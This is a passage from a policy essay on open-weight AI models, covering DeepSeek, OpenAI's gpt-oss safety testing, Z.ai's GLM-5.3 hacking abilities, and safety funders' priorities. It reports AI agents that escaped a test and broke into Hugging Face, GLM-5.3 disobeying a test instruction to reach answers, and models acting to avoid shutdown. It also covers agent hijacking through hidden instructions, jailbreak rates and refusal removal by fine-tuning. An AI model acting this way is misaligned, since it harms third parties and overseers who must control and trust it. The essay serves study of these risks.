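American politicians reacted mainly to DeepSeek's nationality. On 29 January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate American and Chinese AI development. It would have banned importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, and stopped American companies from investing in Chinese AI or doing joint research. Critics noted that the import ban might make it a crime to download R1. The bill would have restricted an open model far more severely than anything in Hawley's 2023 letter about LLaMA, but the reason was the model's Chinese origin. Congress did not pass it in 2025.

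In April the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Its main accusations were that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, altered its answers to suit the party, probably built its models by improperly distilling American ones, and used Nvidia chips subject to export restrictions. None of these was about what a criminal or terrorist could do with the weights, or about a model acting against its developer's wishes.

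Worries about data apply to DeepSeek's own app and website. On 4 February, for instance, Australia's government acted against DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on its systems. Organisations can avoid sending data to DeepSeek by running the model on trusted domestic machines, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out, but they still have to test the model for biases and security weaknesses.

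The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, carried out the most detailed official examination. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Its main results were these:

| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
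| Ability | The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1 |
| Cost of use | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Hijacking | Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions |
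| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

An agent is a system that acts for its user, for example by reading and sending email. An attacker hijacks it by hiding instructions in something it reads. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords. Such attacks harm DeepSeek's users, so the risk is more a reason for businesses to avoid its models than a reason to keep the models from criminals.

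The jailbreaking result bears directly on misuse. CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety training. But the difference between 94% and 8% overstates how much DeepSeek's weaker safety training added to the danger. As with Llama 2, stronger refusals would have protected the public only from people who lacked the skill or patience to remove them. CAISI also did not say in its announcement whether the answers would help a criminal more than a search engine would.

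Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick treated the evaluation as a contest, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That framing may explain why the announcement gives relative figures such as "12 times" without the underlying rates. The framing doesn't make the tests wrong, and CAISI later published results more favourable to DeepSeek on cost.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released in May 2026, found that DeepSeek's newest model was cheaper to use than the most comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. It placed the model about eight months behind the frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose had suggested about two. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included tests it had kept private, which developers can't train for. Amodei had put V3 seven to ten months behind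 American models in January 2025. By these two estimates, the gap had stayed about the same, and the few companies at the frontier had not pulled away from DeepSeek, although Amodei had predicted that they would in reasoning models.

The average combines large gaps in some skills with small gaps in others. V4 Pro solved 32% of CAISI's hardest hacking challenges, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test of expert-level physics, chemistry and biology, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. To know how long they have before an open model acquires a dangerous ability, officials therefore need a separate estimate for each ability.

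### Misuse and the race

Concern about misuse rose among people who tested or studied the models. Several companies that sell AI safety services, including Enkrypt AI, Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs, tested R1 within weeks of its release. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that all of them found serious vulnerabilities. Amodei told ChinaTalk that R1 had done worse than any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether models would provide information about biological weapons, because it refused nothing. He did not think current models were truly dangerous in this way, but thought they might be soon. He had given Congress a similar warning in 2023.

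DeepSeek acknowledged in the revised R1 paper that jailbreaks could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more practical. It also warned that people could fine-tune a public model to remove its protections. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to GPT-4o's, and as superior with a separate system that screens questions and answers. But that system protects only DeepSeek's own service, and anyone who downloads R1 can leave it out.

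Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, was among the most prominent researchers to link DeepSeek with terrorism. In an interview published by VinFuture, *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, he said that terrorists might use freely distributed models like DeepSeek's for disinformation, cyberattacks or even biological weapons. He also worried about losing control of AI, citing experiments in which AI systems had deceived people to avoid being shut down. He thought the systems of the time were not clever enough to be very dangerous, but that this could change within a few years.

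DeepSeek affected Bengio's two worries in different ways. Its open weights gave terrorists a better tool, while the competition it intensified could lead companies and governments to neglect safety. He repeated the second point in Paris in early February when he presented the first International AI Safety Report, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). The UK government had published the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) on 29 January, nine days after R1. But the text was finished in early December, before V3 came out, so it doesn't show how experts reacted to DeepSeek, and Bengio's comments on DeepSeek were his own additions.

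Mowshowitz put more weight on misalignment. He titled one section of his post "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", but he also noticed that DeepSeek had trained R1 to be helpful and harmless without separately training it to be honest. He expected this to cause trouble, because deception is common in human writing and reinforcement learning would strengthen it wherever it earned rewards. He regretted that R1 would bring powerful AI closer, but he could not tell whether it made human extinction more or less likely overall. Part of his uncertainty was about R1's method. R1 seemed to him to reason like an ordinary person with a lot of information, and he wondered whether more computing power alone would take it much further.

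Outside government, R1 strengthened existing fears about misuse, and the main new argument about misalignment concerned the race with China. Officials focused mostly on the rivalry itself, although one aim of Dan Hendrycks's March 2025 strategy was to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. In April 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that Chinese open models could ultimately be more dangerous than Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, because users can remove the open models' safeguards. He estimated that the leading Chinese models were about six months behind, and thought the delay did little to reduce the risk.

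## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the moving baseline for risk, 2025

R1 also changed policy at OpenAI. Eleven days after DeepSeek released the model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that changing course was not the highest priority. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2 in 2019.

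OpenAI argued that even a deliberately harmful version of gpt-oss would fall short of the company's own danger threshold and add little to what people could already download. The argument was reasonable for this release, but the comparison with existing models becomes easier to pass each time anyone publishes a stronger one.

### OpenAI and Meta change places

Altman presented gpt-oss as an American foundation for other people's products, when the strongest open models were Chinese. The larger model could run on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release the models. A bank or hospital that had to keep its data on its own machines could not use ChatGPT, and would probably have chosen a model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta.

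The release suited the Trump administration, which had published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. The plan said that open models help start-ups, academic researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It called for the government to make computing power easier for researchers to obtain and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models, but it left developers to decide whether to publish their models. NTIA had also declined to restrict open weights a year earlier, but it had wanted officials to set thresholds for reconsidering that decision, and the plan contained none.

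Elsewhere, the plan addressed misuse by calling for better screening of DNA orders and for CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks. It also supported research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, but did not connect that research to open weights.

Meta was becoming more cautious about releasing open models. On 30 July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier he had argued that openness made AI safer. He did not say what capability would make him withhold a model, and safety may not have been his only reason. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring, and Meta was spending heavily on a new laboratory whose work it might prefer to sell. The change may not be permanent. *The Powerful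 Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says Meta seemed to have abandoned open models before it prepared to lead the American challenge to Chinese ones with Muse Spark.

### Testing a deliberately harmful version

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more safety testing. Before the release, it followed its own advice to NTIA and tested versions it had fine-tuned as a malicious user might. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether attackers could raise the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

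Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had started treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology that July.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests. They note that other developers had mostly measured how often a model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model whose refusals anyone can remove. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could alter gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from scratch. The team used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and kept both private.

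| Compared with | Altered gpt-oss in biology | Altered gpt-oss in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | Below | Well below |
| o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests | Worse on all tests |
| Other open models | Usually the best, by a small margin | Not compared |

The biology version answered written questions well but remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The nonprofit SecureBio helped run the outside tests, on which this version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than an updated R1 with web access. The special training made little difference to hacking. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and gpt-oss mostly failed because of general weaknesses such as managing its time badly or giving up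 too early.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, accepted that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold. This is the stronger argument for release because it does not rely on what competitors had published. But it depends on OpenAI having found the most harmful version an attacker could make, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training material was limited and their tools fairly simple.

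The comparison with other open models is harder to interpret. OpenAI altered gpt-oss but tested its rivals as published, so it probably exaggerated how much risk gpt-oss added. It also used those rivals as its standard for an acceptable increase in risk, although nobody had measured how dangerous they could become if altered. New models changed the standard during the work. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so it did not test them.

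All this testing concerned misuse. OpenAI's framework also covers an AI system's ability to improve itself, which matters more for loss of control, but Wallace and colleagues left this out of their tests because they judged gpt-oss to be far from the framework's High threshold. They did not try to estimate how many people the release might harm, but the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt addressed that question separately.

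### How ten small additions become a large one

Suppose 1% of novices who attempt a certain attack succeed with the internet alone, and every developer publishes a model only if it raises the success rate by no more than 2 percentage points over the best model already public. The first release raises the rate to 3%, the next to 5%, and the tenth to 21%. Each of the ten developers can truthfully report that its model added only 2 points, but if 100 novices attempt the attack each year, the expected number of successes has risen from one to 21.

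The trouble is that the rule resets the baseline after every release. A developer could instead measure from a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with the internet but no AI. If the limit were 10 points above that baseline, developers could publish five of these models but not the sixth.

Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to High or beyond even if no single release was a clear jump. They also thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

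Withholding a model prevents nothing if an equally capable one is already public. A fixed limit works badly in this situation because, once somebody has published a model above it, the rule still stops everyone else from releasing equally capable ones. Law-abiding users then have fewer models to choose from, and criminals can still use the one already published.

But the reply applies only to models that are equal. In the example, each release is a little better than the last. If the seventh developer waits, the success rate stays at 13% until somebody else publishes a similar model, and then rises to 15%. If that takes six months and 50 people attempt an attack in that time, waiting prevents one successful attack on average. The benefit of holding back therefore depends on how far ahead the model is and how soon a rival will match it. Models with equal test scores can also differ in ways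 that matter to a criminal. Wallace and colleagues mention that one model may be easier to run or fine-tune than another, or may hallucinate less.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI's approach as "based on a moving target", tied to the company's own framework and lacking outside oversight. The last criticism is slightly unfair, since SecureBio took part in the testing, but no outsider could have stopped the release. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Even if OpenAI had perfectly measured how much risk gpt-oss added, it could not have known how much the next developer's model would add.

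### When a rival's release can lower a developer's safeguards

Several companies had written a similar comparison into their safety policies, mainly with closed models in mind. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could reduce its safeguards if another developer released a High-capability system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

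The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied that summer had a looser clause, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. In early 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

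Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, defined risk relative to other public models. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model can hardly do that if another public model already enables it.

These clauses are sensible because a filter that inconveniences many biologists does little good if anyone who means harm can download an unfiltered model. But they also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's clause requires its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, but this limits the problem only slightly when the rival has published weights, because almost any working filter is stronger than one that users can remove. OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss because it had found the model to be below the High threshold.

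### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

These comparisons would matter less if a safeguard lasted after release, but a little more training can remove a model's refusals. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release. Teaching a model a subject it never learned takes far more data and effort than removing refusals.

Developers can try to keep such knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of the models, they removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data. These filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects, and they resisted later fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier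 protections, added after the main training, had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool, so an attacker who can find the right papers may get help understanding them. The experiment used small models, and a larger one might work out more of what the filter removed.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several broader biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss scored about the same on biology as o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' findings, since a model can learn a fact from half as many documents. Wallace and colleagues thought the result might mean that attackers would gain little by restoring the halved biology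 data, but they could not rule out that restoring the filtered material would help.

Filtering training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant, but a hacker needs many of the same skills as any good programmer, and a model can improve those skills through practice.

### Z.ai's two-week delay in 2026

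On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. It wanted to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards because the model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

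Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but wrote in the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had started with the base model behind GLM-5.2, which was already public, and trained it further on a larger and more varied set of tasks. OpenAI had found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability, but Z.ai's experience suggests that this result depended on the starting model and the amount of training.

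The baseline had moved only weeks earlier. CAISI found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model in that field. These are the scores Z.ai published on two tests, as percentages:

| Model | Announced | CyberGym (finding flaws) | ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, open | June 2026 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
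| Kimi K3, open | July 2026 | 80.0 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3, open | August 2026 | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| Mythos 5, closed | Earlier in 2026 | 83.8 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.3 beat the best of these open models by 4.5 points on the first test, which a developer might reasonably call marginal, and by 22 points on the second. The second test matters more for misuse because criminals need a working attack. A developer who could choose the test could have concluded either that the increase was marginal or that it was not.

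During the delay, selected security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai also described systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and a programme to limit its most sensitive functions to verified users. These measures could protect only Z.ai's own service, and the company admitted it could not control what people did with the weights after publication, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

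Z.ai released the weights on schedule. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports, in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), that the company announced the release on the evening of 28 August, while *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, dates the files to 25 August. The licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model. This covers the largest cloud companies, but a criminal group running its own copy would fall below the revenue threshold and would ignore the requirement even if it applied.

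Outside testers confirmed most of the concern. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so their claim that the same techniques failed against Claude deserves some caution. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks the firm set, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

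Estimates of GLM-5.3's ability varied more. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of 13 long simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer gap, using an index compiled by Epoch AI. The gap had probably shrunk since OpenAI released gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and of four to seven months for GLM-5.2.

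Two weeks is very little time to repair software. Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model about five months before Fasano and colleagues wrote, and the trusted defenders it gave access to had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. Z.ai's partners may have found some serious flaws before the public release, but most organisations would have needed longer to install the fixes. The delay did set a useful precedent, since a developer that has postponed one release for safety can more easily do so again.

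Z.ai argued that defenders outside a few large companies also needed strong tools, and an incident in July 2026 supported its argument. OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails had kept American models from helping. A rule against publishing weights would not have stopped the agents, which ran on closed models, and it might have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate.

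GLM-5.3 had a similar but milder fault. In some tests, Irregular told it not to reproduce computer code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answers. Irregular warned that a test which records only whether a model succeeds would miss this behaviour.

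## Where funders put their money, 2023 to 2025

Much of the independent research on misuse and misalignment relied on a small number of funders, so their priorities influenced which danger researchers studied. For example, SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped OpenAI test gpt-oss, had also received money from a fund that OpenAI and three other AI companies set up in 2023. The main safety funders paid for work on both misuse and misalignment. When they explained their choices in public, none of them named the release of open-weight models as a reason for changing priorities.

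### Open Philanthropy's larger budget for catastrophic risks

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommends grants on behalf of donors, chiefly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave away more than $750 million in 2023, for causes from malaria to the welfare of farmed chickens. It groups AI and pandemics together as global catastrophic risks. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), announced that it aimed to roughly double its spending on those risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects.

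The review behind this decision began at the end of 2022, before the LLaMA leak, and much of its reasoning was financial. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed. Its founder had financed another large fund for the same causes, which Open Philanthropy had expected to give tens of billions of dollars eventually. Without that fund, Open Philanthropy's forecast of total philanthropic spending on catastrophic risks fell by more than half.

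Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the benefit of funding a field grows with the logarithm of total funding, F, so the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/F. If a field that expected $40 billion now expects $16 billion, an extra dollar does 2.5 times as much good as before (40/16). The remaining grants looked more valuable because a large donor had disappeared, even though the dangers had not changed.

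Open Philanthropy's assets also fell by about half in 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. They had recovered half the loss by the time Berger wrote. He expected a tighter budget to affect funding for global health more than funding for catastrophic risks, because many health projects were only just good enough to fund.

The other reason was AI itself. After ChatGPT, governments were writing laws and founding safety institutes, so grants for AI policy seemed more likely to achieve something. Berger also wrote that rapid progress had led him personally to expect AI to transform society more than he had previously thought. The financial reasons apply equally to pandemic and AI grants, so they explain a larger budget but not how Open Philanthropy divided it between misuse and misalignment.

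### Biosecurity, policy and tests of dangerous abilities

The biosecurity grants come closest to addressing misuse. In 2023 they went to universities, think tanks and the World Health Organization. Open Philanthropy also asked for information that year on far-UVC light, which might stop germs from spreading indoors. In 2024 it supported scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Berger's annual reviews give no total for these grants. Much of the work would help in any pandemic, whether or not someone used AI to start it.

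AI later became an explicit reason for biosecurity funding. In a call for proposals due in May 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons. It also mentioned increasingly capable AI systems as a possible danger in themselves, so even its biosecurity programme is no longer only about misuse by people.

The AI policy grants are harder to sort. Open Philanthropy's first call for proposals on AI governance, in 2024, covered six subjects, including law, company policy and international agreements, and concerned catastrophic risks in general. The Horizon Institute, which places technology specialists in government, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy gave a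 much larger sum, $97 million, to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) between 2019 and 2021, before LLaMA was leaked, the same newspaper reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Groups like these advise on many subjects, so it is hard to tell from their budgets which danger Open Philanthropy put first.

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put the organisation's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety at about $50 million. The technical team spent about $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents. Some of these helped OpenAI, Anthropic and the American and British governments measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or creating a pandemic. Perhaps half of the technical money went to work that could measure misuse, although the same tests can also reveal skills that would make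 a misaligned system more dangerous.

Berger thought in hindsight that this spending had been too slow. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. He also said the organisation had been slow to notice that better models were making technical research more productive. He regretted the slow start on information security, which includes protecting model weights from theft. Such protection is useful only while a developer intends to keep its weights private.

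### The 2025 call for safety research

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months, with applications due by 15 April 2025. It explained that AI systems might "pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people in the process. Typical grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million. The call listed 21 research areas in five groups:

| Group | Areas | An example of the research it invited |
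|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | Testing whether misaligned AIs could work together to get around human oversight |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | Finding out what makes a model pretend to share its trainers' aims |
| Model transparency | 7 | Using a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | Estimating how often a model would misbehave in situations too rare to test |
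| Alternative approaches | 2 | New ideas for aligning systems far more capable than people |

The area closest to misuse was robust unlearning, which is research on how to erase a model's knowledge of subjects such as virology or hacking. It would be especially valuable for open-weight models if fine-tuning could not restore that knowledge. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites, including the other four in the adversarial group, but not unlearning.

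Open weights also matter to the transparency research, because most outside researchers can get the weights they need only from open releases. The call was therefore offering to fund misalignment research that open-weight developers had made easier.

### Company, British and OpenAI Foundation money

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, focused more on misuse. It launched its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with over $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. According to the launch text in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), the fund's main purpose is to support better tests for dangerous capabilities. The text also links the fund to the companies' promise to the White House to help outsiders find weaknesses in their systems.

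In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 projects that had received more than $5 million in total. Judging by their titles, at least six are about biological or cyber threats. One, by Apollo Research, is clearly about misalignment. It aims to detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals. Some of the others study how to supervise groups of AI agents.

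The Forum also paid for some of the evidence in the bioweapon dispute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, from June 2025, describes SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, and a collection of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio were also funding a laboratory trial with novices, much like the one Hong and colleagues later reported. Independent advisers would review the results before publication and decide when to release them. This was a reasonable precaution, but it also gave a few people control over evidence the public needed.

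Britain's AI Security Institute put more of its grant money into misalignment. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* describes a £15 million fund whose backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, and had made grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The institute justifies the project by citing the risk that future systems will act in ways people cannot fully understand or control.

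A smaller British programme doesn't fit well under either misuse or misalignment. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* that it made 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on what happens when services such as hospitals and energy grids come to depend on AI. A hospital's AI system can fail dangerously even if no criminal misuses it and the model is not misaligned.

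The OpenAI Foundation's commitment is far larger than any of these, but also much vaguer. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its shares in the company were worth about $130 billion when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its chair, Bret Taylor (2025), committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which he compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. He did not say how the Foundation would divide the money between the two or when it would spend it. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, published in March 2026, Taylor expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programmes, which also included jobs and community projects.

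The resilience programme covers both misuse and misalignment. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in June 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The first two mainly concern misuse, while model safety includes work on systems that deceive people or pursue unintended goals. Zaremba recalled that OpenAI's early team had expected success to depend primarily on alignment, which he now considered "only one part of the puzzle".

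One reason he gave was that AI was spreading across industries and countries. This is closer to an argument from proliferation than any other funder's explanation, but he did not mention open weights, and closed products such as ChatGPT had also spread around the world. In an interview with Heath, *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (2026), he said there was no way to align fire or electricity either. Heath noted that this presents AI's advance as inevitable, which is convenient for a foundation whose wealth depends on an AI company's success.

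### Andreessen Horowitz's grants for open models

Some funders wanted more open models. In August 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz began giving grants to open-source AI developers without taking shares in return. The first recipients included Tom Jobbins, who quantized models so that people could run them at home; the creators of vLLM, a program that makes models cheaper to serve to many users; and Eric Hartford, known for fine-tuning models not to refuse requests.

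These grants lowered the cost of using and altering a model after its release. That helped hospitals and hobbyists as well as anyone who wanted a model without safeguards. The firm also had a commercial interest in open models and led a large investment in Mistral in December 2023. The arrival of open models led it to spend money, but it treated them as an opportunity rather than a danger.

### The criticism of 2023

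In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon warned that this network was pushing officials to prioritize the risk of an AI apocalypse, which might draw attention away from other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023) described the influence as covert in Fortune.

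The criticism involved open models because it covered proposals to license AI developers. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a partisan retelling of the Politico story, reports AI researcher Deborah Raji's objection that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would strengthen existing monopolies. A licence could be even harder to comply with for someone who publishes weights and can't supervise every copy. 1a3orn had linked funders to the debate over open models more directly by accusing Open Philanthropy of funding one-sided bioweapon research.

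Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon, which ran the fellowship, was a separate organisation, and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Berger responded at more length the following March. He welcomed hard questions about funders' incentives, wanted more donors to enter the field, and wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees disagreed deeply about the risks. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy (2024) pointed out that it had funded the groups behind two papers with opposing implications. One reported that language models could help untrained people develop pathogens, and the other, RAND's study, found no significant effect.

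RAND's result is good evidence against 1a3orn's charge that the funder would accept only one answer, since the funder had paid for a group that found the other. It does not answer Bordelon's main concern, because researchers can disagree about bioweapons and still draw officials' attention away from subjects that no large donor supports. Levine's reply was also narrow, because Open Philanthropy could influence Washington by choosing which organisations to fund, even if it selected none of the fellows.

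In early 2024 Moskovitz still held part of his fortune in shares of Meta, the leading American publisher of open weights. This complicated the view of some critics that the network served closed AI companies.

### Whether open weights changed funders' priorities

In the reviews, calls and announcements described here, no safety funder named LLaMA, Llama 2, DeepSeek or open-weight releases in general as a reason for changing what it funded. Other funders may have reacted differently, and these funders may have discussed open models privately, but their published reasons explain most of their decisions.

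Several of those reasons came from closed models. ChatGPT brought AI to officials' attention. In his 2025 review, Berger cited evidence that leading models sometimes acted to avoid being shut down or retrained. He also cited statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models were nearing their risk thresholds for biological weapons. Progress at the frontier could therefore justify spending more on both misalignment and misuse. The OpenAI Foundation also had reason to expand because OpenAI's reorganisation had given it far more money.

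The timing of Open Philanthropy's call for misalignment research is only weak evidence of how R1 affected its priorities. It was accepting applications within seven weeks of R1's release, but it had probably planned the call before then. If R1 had persuaded it that misuse was now the greater danger, it could have reduced or redirected the programme. Instead, it expected to spend $40 million over five months, compared with $50 million on technical safety in all of 2024, and said it had substantially more available for good applications.

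Open weights did affect Berger's view of politics. In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's 2025 review, he wrote that opposition from open-source advocates had hurt safety efforts. Given how much open-weight models had helped safety research, he wrote, safety advocates might have avoided that opposition with a different approach. He also thought that the original version of California's bill SB 1047 had mobilised some thoughtful opponents of regulation.

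## Prevent the spread of models or prepare for it: Hendrycks and Toner, 2025

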